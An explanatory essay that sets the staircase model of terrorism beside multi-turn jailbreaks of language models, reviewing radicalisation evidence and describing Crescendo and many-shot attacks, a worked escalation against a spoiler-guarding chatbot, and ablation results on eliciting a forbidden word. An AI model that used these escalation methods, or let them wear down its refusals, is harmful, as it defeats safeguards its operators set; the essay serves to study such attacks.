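# The staircase model of terrorism compared with multi-turn escalation attacks on language models

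## What would it mean for a step in a conversation to last?

The staircase model of terrorism is a psychological theory that Fathali Moghaddam published in 2005. It describes how a few of the many people who share a grievance come to commit violence by climbing from floor to floor, seeing fewer options on each. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can also be attacked in steps. A user starts with an innocent request and asks for slightly more each time, until the model gives a reply it would have refused to give if asked outright. How far the resemblance goes depends on what each step changes. In Moghaddam's theory, the steps change a person. A language model four steps into a conversation may have changed in some comparable way, or it may be exactly the same program as before, with a longer text as its input.

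### How a model writes a reply

A language model is a mathematical function. Text goes in, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and out comes a probability for every token that could follow. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the function again, until the reply is complete. Two things determine the probabilities. The weights are numbers, billions of them in most current models, which training has fixed and which ordinary conversation does not alter. The context is all the text that the model reads before it writes: the operator's instructions, the user's messages and the model's own earlier replies. Write $c$ for the context, $\theta$ for the weights and $y = (y_1, \dots, y_n)$ for a reply of $n$ tokens. The reply is then a draw from

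$$p(y \mid c, \theta) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid c, y_{<t}, \theta),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens of the reply that are already there.

Suppose a publisher runs a chatbot for readers of detective novels and has trained it not to give away endings. A reader asks about a novel in which someone dies at a lighthouse. In the first turn (one user message and the model's reply), she asks where the story takes place. Next she asks who was on the island the night of the death, and then whether the lighthouse keeper has an alibi. In the fourth turn, she asks what the keeper does in the last chapter, and the model's answer names him as the murderer. If she had started with "Who did it?", the model would have declined to answer.

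By the fourth turn, the context holds four questions and three answers because the application sends the earlier ones again. In its guide for programmers, OpenAI describes each request to its models as "independent and stateless", so programmers create a conversation by attaching the earlier messages to every new request. Anthropic's *Understanding the context window* describes the same process for Claude, in which each input contains the whole history plus the new message, and the reply becomes part of a later input.

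In the formula, a conversation can affect later replies only through the weights or the text. If the weights stay fixed and the service stores no memory, a fresh copy of the model given the lighthouse transcript up to the fourth question has the same distribution of replies as the copy that took part in the conversation. Whatever "changed" between the first turn and the fourth is therefore in the text. The model also builds up internal activity as the conversation proceeds, and services cache some of it to save computing, but the model can recompute that activity from the text and the weights if the cache is deleted.

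### Refusal training, jailbreaks and success rates

A model that has only learned to continue text has no particular tendency to refuse. Developers add one by further training. In the simplest version, which *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) sets out, the training set $\mathcal{D}$ combines ordinary requests and good answers with harmful requests and polite refusals, and training adjusts the weights to minimise

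$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}, \theta)\right],$$

where $x$ is a request and $y$ the reply that the developers want. The loss falls as the model gives those replies more probability. It takes surprisingly few refusals. Citing earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues, the paper reports that a share of about 5% often suffices for safe replies to about 95% of harmful prompts.

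This procedure does not delete what the model knows. The publisher's chatbot still has the lighthouse keeper's guilt in its weights. Training has made refusal the likely continuation of certain contexts, and a different context can make it unlikely again. The mechanism of refusal also varies between models. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) applied three training methods to three models of eight or nine billion weights and found that the method, as well as the data, altered how a model computes a refusal internally. A finding about how conversation wears down refusal in one model may therefore not hold for another.

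A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its training taught it to refuse. Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024), in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, introduced Crescendo, the best-known escalating dialogue, in which each request builds on the model's previous answers. Many-shot prompting instead fills the context with invented examples of a compliant assistant. Both change $c$ but not $\theta$. In their survey *Building Safe GenAI Applications*, Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) distinguish attacks that exploit the conversation's history from attacks that reword one prompt until some version works. Rewording attacks don't belong with Crescendo and many-shot prompting, because the model need not carry anything from one attempt to the next.

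Researchers score jailbreaks by attack success rate, the share of attempts that a judge counts as having produced the forbidden reply. For a fixed context this estimates the total probability of all the replies in the forbidden set $F$:

$$\sum_{y \in F} p(y \mid c, \theta).$$

The judge may be a list of keywords, a trained classifier or another language model, and it makes mistakes. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025), Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues found that verdicts from automated scorers did not always match their definition of success, so they carried out five attacks by hand for close study.

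The counting rule matters at least as much as the judge. Russinovich and colleagues tried Crescendo ten times on each of 50 tasks against OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4. Crescendo succeeded in 56.2% of attempts on average, but in 98% of tasks if one success in ten attempts is enough. Even an attack that works one time in five will work at least once in ten independent tries about 89% of the time. The counting rule can also reverse a ranking. In the same experiment, an automated rewording method called PAIR beat many-shot prompting by 40% to 37% on average but lost to it by 76% to 86% on the any-of-ten count. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published conclusions about which model is safer, or which attack is stronger, rest on comparisons of unlike quantities. The average is the better number for judging what a step in a conversation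 does, because it estimates the probability that the step is supposed to have changed.

### Chance and hidden reasoning

Two copies with the same distribution will still often write different replies, because each token is drawn at random. Setting the temperature, which controls the amount of randomness, to zero makes the software always take the most probable token, but this does not remove every difference. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the remaining differences to the load on the server. A busy server processes more requests together, which changes the order in which the chips add numbers and therefore the rounding. Anthropic's newest models reject any temperature other than the default, according to *Thinking*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation.

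So a single changed reply is no evidence that the model has changed, and an experimenter has to repeat each condition many times. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran 20 automated attacks for each model and objective, a respectable number for this literature. If the true success rate is one half, an estimate from 20 runs has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. Two such estimates would have to differ by roughly 30 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

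The other complication is what counts as "the same text". Many recent models write out reasoning before the visible reply, and that reasoning is part of the context of later turns if the service keeps it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes a conversation in which messages and replies carry over from turn to turn but the reasoning does not. The company's guide to conversation state also lists a setting that, on models supporting it, feeds the reasoning from earlier turns into the next reply. Claude Opus models from version 4.5 onward keep the reasoning from all earlier turns by default, while older ones keep only that of the current turn. Users see at most a summary of the reasoning. Two transcripts that look identical on the screen can therefore be different contexts, and part of what a conversation has accumulated may be in text that the experimenter cannot read.

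### Four things that "lasting" could mean

The shortest-lived effect lasts only for the rest of one reply. Each token depends on the tokens before it, so if the chatbot's fourth answer begins "In the last chapter, the keeper", a refusal is no longer a natural way to finish the sentence. The earlier tokens in the reply are the $y_{<t}$ in the formula, and their effect doesn't require any earlier turns.

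Inertia is a tendency that continues within a conversation after the topic or pressure that caused it has gone. Suppose the reader learns who the murderer is, then asks for a bread recipe, and then asks for the ending of a different novel. If the chatbot gives that ending away more readily than it would have in a new conversation, the earlier turns have had an effect that isn't specific to the lighthouse story.

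Carry-over is an effect of one conversation on a later one. For example, the publisher's application might store a note that this reader likes to know how books end, and add it to the context when she returns next week. The model would then start from a different $c$ with the same $\theta$. Reopening an old conversation is different because it continues the same conversation. OpenAI's service can store a conversation under a permanent identifier and resume it on another device or in a later session. The lighthouse turns would then be as effective after a month as after a minute, because the service kept them in a file.

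Of the four, a change of weights lasts longest and is most like a change in a person. It would happen if the publisher trained the next version of the chatbot on its logged conversations, including the one about the lighthouse. The new weights $\theta'$ would then affect every reader, even with the original exchange in no one's context. Talking to the model does not change its weights unless somebody then trains it on the conversation. OpenAI states that it does not train on data sent through its API without the customer's explicit consent.

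### Four tests

One test is to **delete the earlier turns**, send the fourth question alone many times, and compare how often the model produces the ending with and without them. A lower rate without them means that the earlier turns had their effect by being in the context. If the rate doesn't change, either the steps were never necessary or their effect lies somewhere other than the visible text. The judge must also tell a refusal from a request for clarification, because "What does he do in the last chapter?" makes no sense to a model that hasn't been told about the keeper.

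Bullwinkel and colleagues ran a version of this test that avoids the problem. They kept the final reply fixed and gave the model only the most recent turns before it, varying how many they included. They then measured the reply's harmfulness with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property from a model's internal activations. The more turns they included, the less harmful the probe generally rated the reply. This is good evidence that earlier turns affect how the model processes the reply, but it doesn't show how likely the model would be to write that reply.

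On some recent models, deleting a message affects more than the experimenter intends, because it also invalidates all the reasoning after it. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that certain Claude models now check whether the messages before a stored piece of reasoning are unchanged. If any have been edited, reordered or deleted, the request fails, or the developer can choose to have the reasoning dropped. An experimenter can make a cleaner comparison by stripping the hidden reasoning from both the full dialogue and the shortened one.

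Another test is to **give the same text to a fresh copy** of the model by pasting the whole transcript into a new session and asking the fourth question there. By the formula, a model with fixed weights and no memory will give away the ending at the same rate in both sessions. If the rates differ, something besides the visible transcript affected the answers, such as a stored note, retained reasoning or a new version of the model that the company has released under the same name. Anthropic's rules can mislead here too. On four of its models, only the account that produced a piece of reasoning, or one linked to it, can reuse that reasoning. The service drops it without an error when another account sends it, so a copy under an unlinked account would receive less text than the original did.

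One way to test whether gradual escalation matters is to present the same content all at once or in another order. If escalation matters, the content should then have less effect. The result depends on what counts as the same content. Bullwinkel and colleagues put an entire escalating dialogue, including the model's own answers, into a single user message. The probe's readings were nearly identical to those for the original dialogue, and the single message generally still worked as a jailbreak. This evidence, from five dialogues and two variants of one small model, suggests that it makes little difference whether the text arrives in stages or who wrote it.

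*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) reports what at first appears to be the opposite result, using harmless tasks. Fifteen models received instructions for jobs such as writing a short program, either whole or split into pieces and given one piece per turn. Average performance was 90% with the whole instruction and 65% with the pieces. But the two conditions differ in more than timing, because only the piecemeal conversations contained the models' own guesses and premature solutions, which later answers relied on. The lighthouse reader could run the test either by pasting in the full transcript as one message or by listing her four questions together, but only the pasted transcript would separate the order of events from the words those events produced. Shuffling the exchanges would then show whether a rising order adds anything to the effect of the same words.

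**Return to a neutral topic.** After the keeper's exposure, the experimenter changes the subject to bread for a few turns, then asks for the ending of an unrelated novel. If the model refuses at its normal rate, the effect was tied to the lighthouse. A lower rate suggests inertia, provided that the comparison is with an equally long conversation that never came near an ending, since Laban and Hayashi's results show that models can do worse over several turns even when nobody presses them. If the rate is lower, the experimenter should delete the lighthouse turns, keep the bread turns, and ask again. If the refusals return, the inertia was conditioning, the effect of text still in the context. If they don't, the bread turns may have picked up some of the earlier tone, and deleting them too would show whether they had.

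## What does the staircase model claim, and how well does the evidence support it?

Moghaddam, a social psychologist, presented his model in the journal *American Psychologist*. He describes a building with a ground floor and five floors above it, connected by a staircase that narrows towards the top. Nearly everyone stays on the ground floor. Whether people remain on a floor or climb depends on which doors they believe are open to them there. The narrowing therefore represents a shrinking set of perceived options, which may leave out doors that are actually open.

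### The six floors

The process on the staircase's ground floor is relative deprivation, the feeling that one's group has less than it deserves in comparison with another group. King and Taylor (2011), in *The Radicalization of Homegrown Jihadists*, trace the idea to a survey of American military personnel during the Second World War. Airmen complained more about promotion than military police did, even though the air force promoted many more people, because those who missed out kept seeing colleagues move up. The comparison matters more than income, so a law graduate from a minority may earn a good living and still resent that nearly all public offices go to the majority. He climbs to the next floor once he wants to do something about it.

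On the first floor, a person looks for a remedy. He asks whether someone like him can rise by merit and whether decision-makers give him any say. If he becomes a judge, or his party gets a fair hearing in parliament, he has no reason to climb further. If he finds both routes blocked, he takes his anger up to the second floor.

The process there is displaced aggression, which is anger directed at a target other than its cause. The graduate's own government has shut him out, but the speakers he listens to blame a foreign power (the United States, in Moghaddam's main case), and he learns to blame it too. Most people go no further than talk. Those who look for a chance to turn their anger into physical violence reach the third floor.

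There they gradually adopt the morality of a terrorist organisation, in which the cause justifies any means. Moghaddam calls this moral engagement. The recruits feel that they are doing their duty, though to outsiders their conscience seems to have stopped working. Isolation, comradeship, secrecy and fear tie them to the organisation. The graduate now has a second life that his family doesn't know about.

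On the fourth floor, the recruit joins the organisation, usually as part of a small cell, and takes on a role such as fund-raiser or recruiter. He comes to see the organisation as legitimate and to divide the world into us and them. Moghaddam says that a recruit at this stage has hardly any chance of leaving alive. On the lower floors, people lose options because they stop seeing them, but here the way out may really have closed.

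The fifth floor is the attack. Moghaddam assumes that people have innate inhibitions against killing one another and that an attacker has to sidestep them. The attacker does this by counting civilians as part of the enemy and exaggerating the distance between them and his own group. Conformity and obedience within the cell make this easier, much as they did in laboratory experiments where ordinary people followed orders to hurt a stranger.

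### A metaphor that makes claims about people

In an easily missed passage of the article, Moghaddam says he offers the staircase as a metaphor for organising what psychologists know, not as a formal model to test against alternatives. Lygre (2009), in *Terrorisme*, a Norwegian thesis on the evidence for the staircase, objects that a theory nobody can falsify explains little and gives researchers few predictions to work with. Her objection is fair, but Moghaddam also makes claims about who climbs, why and in what order, and these can be wrong even if the staircase is only a metaphor.

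In the other passage, Moghaddam says that recruits whom an organisation uses as foot soldiers pass through recruitment, training and attack within 24 hours. They climb the two highest floors in a day, although they may have spent years on the lower ones. It seems unlikely that an organisation could give someone a new moral outlook in that time, so these recruits either had most of it already or could carry out the attack without it.

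The claims are easier to test in symbols. Let $F_k$ mean that a person has been on floor $k$, with the ground floor as $F_0$. On a strict reading, nobody reaches a floor without passing through the one below it:

$$P(F_{k+1} \mid \text{not } F_k) = 0.$$

The share of people who reach the top is then the share on the ground floor multiplied by the chance of climbing each flight:

$$P(F_5) = P(F_0)\prod_{k=0}^{4} P(F_{k+1} \mid F_k).$$

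If one person in ten climbed each of the five flights, one in 100,000 of those on the ground floor would reach the top. The one-in-ten figure is invented, but it shows how the model accounts for a rare outcome without assuming a rare type of person, which is part of its appeal. The explanation depends on people moving from each floor to the next, so studies that confirm the existence of resentment, conformity or obedience offer little support for the model unless they also show that one leads to the next.

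### Evidence for the floors and for the steps

For each process in the model, and for some related theories she added, Lygre searched for empirical studies of the process in general, its connection with terrorism, and the transition from one floor to the next. Her six numbered steps correspond to Moghaddam's ground floor and the five above it. The table gives her ratings for the processes.

| Floor | Process | Evidence that the process exists | Evidence linking it to terrorism |
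|---|---|---|---|
| Ground | Relative deprivation | Literature reviews | None found |
| First | Belief in one's own effectiveness; rational choice; terror management | Literature reviews | None found |
| Second | Displaced aggression | Single studies from before 1999 | None found |
| Third | Moral commitment to the organisation | None found | None found |
| Third | Us-versus-them categories; dehumanisation | Literature reviews | None found |
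| Third and fifth | Sidestepping inhibitions | Single studies from 1999 to 2009 | None found |
| Fourth | Indoctrination | Literature reviews | Literature reviews |
| Fifth | Conformity; obedience | Literature reviews | None found |

Most of the processes are well established in ordinary social psychology. Those on the middle floors have the weakest ratings. The evidence for displaced aggression comes from four studies published between 1950 and 1963, and Lygre found no evidence on moral commitment to a terrorist organisation, the idea that most distinguishes Moghaddam's account from others. Indoctrination is the only process with a direct link to terrorism. However, the reviews supporting it concern suicide attacks, and one of them places indoctrination after the organisation has chosen the attacker. Its purpose at that stage is to keep him from backing out, so it does little to explain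 how he reached that point.

The evidence for the steps is much thinner. Researchers had tested only one of the five transitions, from the ground floor to the first, in a single 1987 study of 74 gay men and lesbians in Toronto. That study examined the relation between relative deprivation and people's belief in their own effectiveness, not terrorism. Lygre found no study of the other four transitions, which means they are untested, not disproved. She acknowledges that her thesis may have missed relevant work, because she searched for exact phrases and could read only what her university's library gave access to. *Terrorism as a process* (Lygre, Eid and colleagues, 2011) later presented a critical review of the staircase in an international journal.

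Still, one of her arguments against the staircase doesn't depend on the search. Each process on the lower floors is distinct, but on the upper three, the division between us and them, commitment to the organisation and the weakening of inhibitions all grow from one floor to the next. These look more like processes increasing in parallel than separate floors. It is also unclear which causes which. A sharp sense of us and them might lead somebody to join the organisation, or he might pick it up from its members after joining.

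Lygre suggests a different explanation, borrowed from a classic puzzle in the psychology of problem-solving. A doctor has to destroy a tumour with radiation, but a ray strong enough to do so would also destroy the healthy tissue in its path. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they combine only at the tumour. Terrorism might likewise result when several independent influences meet in one person, in any order. Lygre has no more direct evidence for this explanation than Moghaddam has for his, but the two lead to different predictions, because in hers nobody has to finish with one influence before the next begins.

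She also reads Moghaddam as treating deprivation as necessary and sufficient for reaching the first floor. This seems too strong, since he starts by observing that most people who feel deprived stay on the ground floor. King and Taylor's reading fits the article better: they describe the staircase as a decision tree, in which a person's reaction on each floor may or may not lead to the next.

A more recent comparison, *An international tournament of risk factors for radical intentions*, supports some of the content of the floors but not their order. It used data from 40 countries to compare twelve of the strongest known correlates of radical intentions. Perceived discrimination and moral neutralisation, the habit of finding excuses for violence, both remained associated with radical intentions. Perceived discrimination resembles Moghaddam's ground floor, and moral neutralisation resembles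 his third floor. But the data describe individuals' intentions and cannot show that anyone had moved from perceiving discrimination to excusing violence.

### What five models share

If terrorism develops in stages, researchers working separately might be expected to find similar ones. King and Taylor compared five models that made no reference to each other. Three are linear: Moghaddam's, an earlier one by Randy Borum that starts with "it's not right" and ends with demonising an enemy, and the New York Police Department's. Quintan Wiktorowicz's model of how people joined a British Islamist group is partly linear. Marc Sageman's model has no fixed order. In it, moral outrage, a belief that the West is at war with Islam, personal experience of mistreatment and contact with like-minded people reinforce one another.

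The models differ on the number of stages and on whether stages exist at all. They mainly share two ingredients, relative deprivation and a crisis of identity. Critics of relative deprivation point out that many terrorists come from the middle class. King and Taylor reply that it depends on how people feel about a comparison, so a terrorist's income can't confirm it or rule it out. Dozens of studies have found that anger at the treatment of one's group predicts collective action such as protest, while a sense of personal disadvantage is associated with depression and low self-esteem. These findings support the group comparison on Moghaddam's ground floor only if what is true of protesters is also true of terrorists, which is in doubt.

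The evidence supports the fourth floor less well. On this floor of Moghaddam's model, an established organisation selects recruits and absorbs them. But King and Taylor cite an estimate that 12 of 21 serious plots in the West between 2004 and 2009 were entirely autonomous, with no direction from a foreign jihadist organisation. Such plotters influence each other, and a group of friends can produce plenty of conformity, but no recruiter has to admit them, and there may be no organisation that could stop them from leaving. The fourth floor therefore describes an underground movement better than a few friends acting on their own.

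Agreement among models is weak evidence about people, because most research in the field cannot show whether a factor causes radicalisation or only accompanies it. Gøtzsche-Astrup (2018), in *The time for causal designs*, compared seven approaches to radicalisation. He found that over the previous decade researchers had become better at measuring what they meant to measure and at reaching conclusions that hold beyond one group, but had made far less progress in showing that a supposed cause has an effect. If a survey finds that people who feel humiliated are more likely to support political violence, humiliation may have led to the support, or extremist friends may have taught them to see everyday slights as humiliations.

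An experiment can separate the two by randomly assigning some participants to experience exclusion and then comparing their attitudes with those of the others. Researchers cannot ethically continue such an experiment to find out who joins a terrorist group. They can therefore test single floors this way, but not the whole staircase, and they need other methods to connect attitudes measured in a laboratory with killing.

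Gøtzsche-Astrup's own summary of the evidence also has a different starting point, bad experiences in a person's life that leave him uncertain or feeling that he no longer matters. He then looks for a group with strong norms and takes on its identity, including values so sacred to its members that they may use violence to defend them. This route need not begin with a grievance about one's people, so the law graduate might start to climb because of a divorce.

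### Opinion and action

A more basic objection is that the staircase puts beliefs and actions in one sequence, moving from what a person thinks on the third floor to what he does on the fourth. McCauley and Moskalenko (2017), in *Understanding Political Radicalization*, regard the difference between justifying terrorism and joining a terrorist group as the crucial one, and note that in Moghaddam's model it is just one more step.

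The two-pyramids model replaces the staircase with one pyramid for opinions and one for actions. The opinion pyramid rises from people who don't care about a cause, through those who sympathise with it and those who think it justifies violence, to those who feel a personal duty to fight. The action pyramid rises from people who do nothing, through legal activists and those who break the law, to terrorists, whose illegal acts target civilians. People can move up or down either pyramid and can skip levels.

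Their best-known figure is that 99% of people with radical ideas never act on them. They cite polls in which at least 5% of Muslims in the United States and Britain said that suicide bombing of civilians in defence of Islam was often or sometimes justified, which they project to about 50,000 adults in each country. Perhaps hundreds take part in jihadist violence, and 500 would be 1% of 50,000. The share of people with radical ideas who act may be even lower, since some of those who act never held the opinion. But this doesn't count against Moghaddam's model, in which nearly everyone also stops before the top of the staircase.

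The main difficulty for the staircase model is people who act without holding radical opinions. McCauley and Moskalenko list seven mechanisms that can lead someone to violence without radical ideas, including love for a friend who is already involved, a wish for status, and a slippery slope of small acts that become more serious. They cite Sageman's examples of people who joined a militant group through relatives or friends and adopted its ideology only afterwards. In the symbols used earlier, these people reached $F_4$ without $F_3$. The model could accommodate them if it allowed moral engagement to begin after joining, but the order of its floors would then no longer rule anything out. *Ideological and Behavioural Radicalisation into Terrorism* (2019) also argues that belief and behaviour can come in either order. Its evidence comes from participants in genocide, who often acted under pressures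 that a terrorist recruit in a peaceful country does not face.

Individual cases give mixed evidence on whether radical opinion leads to action. Humam al-Balawi, who killed himself in an attack on a CIA base in Afghanistan, had praised jihad on the internet for months without doing anything. He acted only after Jordanian intelligence had sent him to Pakistan. As far as one can tell from outside, the difference was opportunity. Clayton Waagner, who closed abortion clinics across the United States with anthrax threats, turned to crime as he held his stillborn granddaughter and thought of abortion. In his case, opinion led to action in a moment of strong feeling. McCauley and Moskalenko admit that people like him, who act alone out of sympathy for victims, challenge their own separation of the opinion and action pyramids.

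McCauley and Moskalenko's pyramid model is also hard to test. Because people can enter at any level, skip levels and go back down, hardly any life story could contradict it. The pyramids classify people well but don't explain why anyone moves between levels. One comparison that McCauley and Moskalenko report supports the staircase model. In 2010, researchers compared 58 convicted al-Qaeda-inspired terrorists with 28 Muslims who held radical but non-violent views. The radicals were more likely to have taken part in political protest, had jobs and attended university. This fits the staircase model's claim that people who find a way to be heard stop on the first floor, but it would also be expected if people with more settled lives are simply more likely to protest than to commit terrorism.

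### Order and speed in dated biographies

One way to test the order of steps is to date them. In *Toward a Behavioral Model of “Homegrown” Radicalization Trajectories*, Klausen, Campion and colleagues (2016) did this for 68 Americans who were inspired by al-Qaeda and convicted of terrorism offences. Using court documents, the offenders' online posts, official investigations and press interviews, they recorded the first date on which each person showed any of 24 signs, such as open disillusionment with religious or political authorities, quarrels at the local mosque or an attempt to join a group abroad. Each sign belonged to one of four stages adapted from the police model: pre-radicalisation, detachment from one's earlier life, immersion among like-minded peers, and steps towards violence. The researchers counted time backwards from the arrest or attack.

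This tests whether the stages occur in order, because the researchers fixed the stages in advance but not the dates. The stages could therefore appear out of order. For example, a man might quarrel with his imam only after he has tried to go abroad. The researchers expected a predictable sequence and a process that takes months or years. Some signs were less useful than they had hoped. Dropping out of school, for example, had looked like a good early warning but often did not indicate growing radicalisation.

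The test of the staircase model is indirect, though, because most of Moghaddam's floors consist of beliefs and feelings. Klausen and colleagues point out that researchers have no measure of belief, only of behaviour. A court file may show when a man bought a plane ticket, but not when he began to think that killing civilians was right.

The choice of people creates a bigger problem. All 68 had reached the end, so their biographies can show how often offenders passed through a stage, but not how often people at that stage went on to offend. In an American government study that Klausen and colleagues criticise, the terrorists in 91% of the 22 cases had been in contact with other extremists or had watched jihadist videos. Nobody can calculate a risk from that figure without knowing how many people do these things and never commit a crime. The same problem applies to every flight of the staircase.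 The model requires $P(F_{k+1} \mid F_k)$, but biographies of terrorists give something closer to $P(F_k \mid F_5)$.

Researchers and practitioners disagree about how fast people climb the staircase. An FBI official told Klausen and colleagues that the chance to intervene is "a matter of days, not weeks", and a charity worker who deals with terrorist offenders in Britain said that some go almost straight from start to finish. Most researchers think commitment grows over years. Muro (2024) gives a range from a few months to several years. Much of this disagreement is about when to start counting, so the different figures could all be true of the same person. Klausen and colleagues start when a person first identifies with an extremist ideology. A police officer may start when the person first talks about an attack. Moghaddam's 24 hours start with recruitment and leave out everything that made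 the recruit available.

The dates in the biographies are also too imprecise for the fastest cases. The researchers graded each date as exact, accurate to within a month, or estimated with an error of up to three months. Two events from the same week may therefore be recorded in the wrong order or months apart.

Some researchers do find stages. *Understanding the psychological aspects of the radicalisation process* analysed how people spoke about their involvement and sorted their statements into five stages, from fascination with a cause to terrorist involvement. The analysts developed the stages from those statements, so a study of new people would be needed to show whether others follow them. *Beyond binary*, a study of violent and non-violent roles in terrorism that draws on non-public case files, warns against reading its own scale of roles as a path. People may hold several roles at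 once, skip steps or move backward, and the role someone holds when referred to the authorities may be temporary.

### How lasting is the change?

Moving backward can mean a change in behaviour or in belief. Researchers distinguish disengagement, in which a person stops taking part in violence, from deradicalisation, in which he gives up the belief that justified it. Reoffending is a third measure and usually refers to a new offence after release from prison. In McCauley and Moskalenko's terms, a person can move to the bottom of the action pyramid while staying near the top of the opinion pyramid.

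In *Understanding (non)involvement in terrorist violence*, Schuurman and Carthy (2023) compared 103 people from Europe and North America whose radicalisation led to terrorist violence with 103 whose radicalisation did not. Those who became violent more often belonged to a movement or group that saw violence as the only strategy, and more often had access to weapons. Self-control, raising children while radicalised, and belonging to an extremist group that also used means other than violence were associated with staying out of violence. From these findings, Schuurman and Carthy warn prevention programmes that someone whom the authorities have stopped from committing violence is likely to remain radicalised, and that the way they stopped him may make him more dangerous later.

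This comparison suits the question better than biographies of terrorists alone, because it includes people who went part of the way. It also bears on whether options narrow, since something like a child or a group with other plans may have kept another course open for the non-violent group, even after they had adopted extremist views. But the study shows only an association, and people who become parents may differ in other ways from those who don't. The study also can't show how common either outcome is, because the researchers chose equal numbers of each.

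People do leave terrorism and change their minds about it, even after serious involvement. *Motivational dynamics of German Salafist jihadists* follows three convicted men into jihadism and out again. Three cases cannot show how often this happens, and interviews are poorly suited to testing Moghaddam's strongest claim, that recruits who try to leave from the fourth floor usually die. If he is right, most of those who tried are not alive to be interviewed. Arrests also complicate the evidence, because they remove men from their terrorist cells whether or not they would have left on their own.

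Moghaddam's 2005 staircase model covers the climb towards terrorism in much more detail than the way back down. *Terrorism, radicalization and de-radicalization* (Doosje, Moghaddam and colleagues, 2016) reduces the climb to three phases: sensitivity to extremist ideas, group membership, and action. It includes deradicalisation in the same model.

Reconviction is a clear-cut measure of whether someone has offended again, but it doesn't show whether a change in their beliefs has lasted. A released man may stay out of trouble because he has changed his mind, because the police are watching him, because his group no longer exists or because he has a family to support. Only the first of these is deradicalisation. A low reoffending rate is therefore possible even if beliefs have hardly changed, and a new offence may have causes other than the old beliefs. To find out whether deradicalisation lasts,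 researchers would have to follow the same people for years after their release and record beliefs and behaviour separately.

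## How does an escalating dialogue work, and does each step matter?

Researchers can test whether a step in an escalating dialogue matters by deleting it and measuring what happens, which they can't do with a terrorist's steps up the staircase. Russinovich and colleagues did this for Crescendo, the attack that the lighthouse conversation imitates.

Each message in a Crescendo dialogue refers back to the model's last answer, so the user barely has to mention the goal. In the detective novel example, the reader who wanted the ending never had to type the word "murderer". Filters that scan the user's messages have little to catch, since most of the sensitive text comes from the model. Russinovich and colleagues attribute the effect to language models' tendency to continue patterns and to give heavy weight to recent text, especially text they generated themselves. They also compare it to the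 foot-in-the-door technique, in which people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a bigger one.

Because each question builds on the model's earlier answers, a dialogue that works on one model may fail on another. Russinovich and colleagues wrote a program that uses GPT-4 as the attacker. They then put the questions from successful dialogues, unchanged, to a different model. On one political misinformation task, the questions still worked at least 90% of the time. On two other tasks, the success rate was close to zero, perhaps partly because some questions referred to an answer the second model had never given.

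Attacks also seem to work less well when the whole dialogue is planned in advance. A method that writes all its questions before the conversation starts averaged 36% on GPT-4 and 42% on Google's Gemini Pro, compared with 56% and 83% for Crescendo. The two methods differ in other ways, but Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, found something similar when they split five multi-turn attacks into interchangeable parts. The part that writes the questions made the most difference, and the two strongest attacks both write each question after reading the previous answer.

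### Leaving out a step

In the omission experiment, the forbidden result was a paragraph containing a particular swear word. The model was LLaMA-2 70B, whose weights Meta had published, so the researchers could read its probabilities directly. The dialogue had three requests: a short history of English profanity, a short history of the swear word, and a paragraph "using it". When this model's reply begins with "Sure", it usually complies. When it begins with "I", it usually goes on to "cannot" or "apologize". Russinovich and colleagues therefore measured success by the probability of the first word,

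$$p(y_1 = \text{Sure} \mid c, \theta),$$

and changed only the context $c$. Reading the probability directly also avoids the chance errors that come from counting successes over a few runs.

| Requests in the conversation | Success of the last one |
|---|---|
| Second alone | 36.2% |
| First, then second | 99.99% |
| Second, then third | 17.3% |
| First, second, then third | 99.9% |
| First, second, then third with the swear word named | Below 1% |

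The first request raised the success rate of the second by 64 percentage points and that of the third by 83, but it was not necessary. Without it, the second still succeeded 36% of the time and the third 17%. If the steps worked like the floors in a strict reading of Moghaddam's model, a dialogue missing one would never succeed.

The 17.3% figure is the more surprising of the two, because the model had already complied with the second request. If one act of compliance were enough to produce the next, the third request should have succeeded more often. A possible explanation is that the model wrote a different history of the word, perhaps one with more warnings, when it wasn't first asked about profanity in general. An experimenter could test this by deleting only the first exchange and keeping the second reply word for word.

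Another of their tests makes that explanation plausible. Russinovich and colleagues cut the model's last reply before the third request down to its first sentence, then added the other sentences back one at a time. The probability of compliance rose with each addition, except when they added a reminder that the word was controversial. The fourth sentence had the largest effect, but the probability still climbed to 100% without it, and removing other influential sentences gave similar results. No single sentence seems to have been necessary, which fits Lygre's weak rays, meeting at the tumour from several directions, better than a flight of stairs. The effect also built up within a single reply, which suggests that the turn is not the natural unit of escalation.

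An even simpler test included no request that the model could refuse. The researchers gave the same model a friendly sentence from one man to another and measured how likely it was to continue "You" with an obscenity. As they added increasingly angry sentences, the probability rose. A model that has learned how people write will assign a higher probability to swearing in an angry scene, and this may explain part of Crescendo's effect.

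### Does the model become more willing?

The earlier turns in this Crescendo dialogue seem to have made one vague request look like an ordinary continuation of a history lesson, rather than making the model more compliant with each answer. In the last row of the table, the earlier requests are the same and the user wants the same paragraph, but he names the swear word instead of writing "it", and success falls from 99.9% to below 1%. If the earlier turns had made the model generally more likely to write profanity, both wordings should have had similar success rates.

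The experiment is evidence against a large general increase in the model's likelihood of complying, but it leaves open a small one, because the table has no figure for the explicit request on its own. If, for example, that request would have succeeded 0.01% of the time without the earlier turns and 0.9% with them, those turns would have made success ninety times as likely, but it would still be rare. The swear word in the newest message may be such a strong cue for refusal that it hides a real but small effect of the earlier turns.

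The measure is also less precise than the percentages suggest. A reply that begins with "Sure" might still print the word with asterisks, or discuss it for a paragraph without using it. The third request is so vague that the model could do either and still appear to comply.

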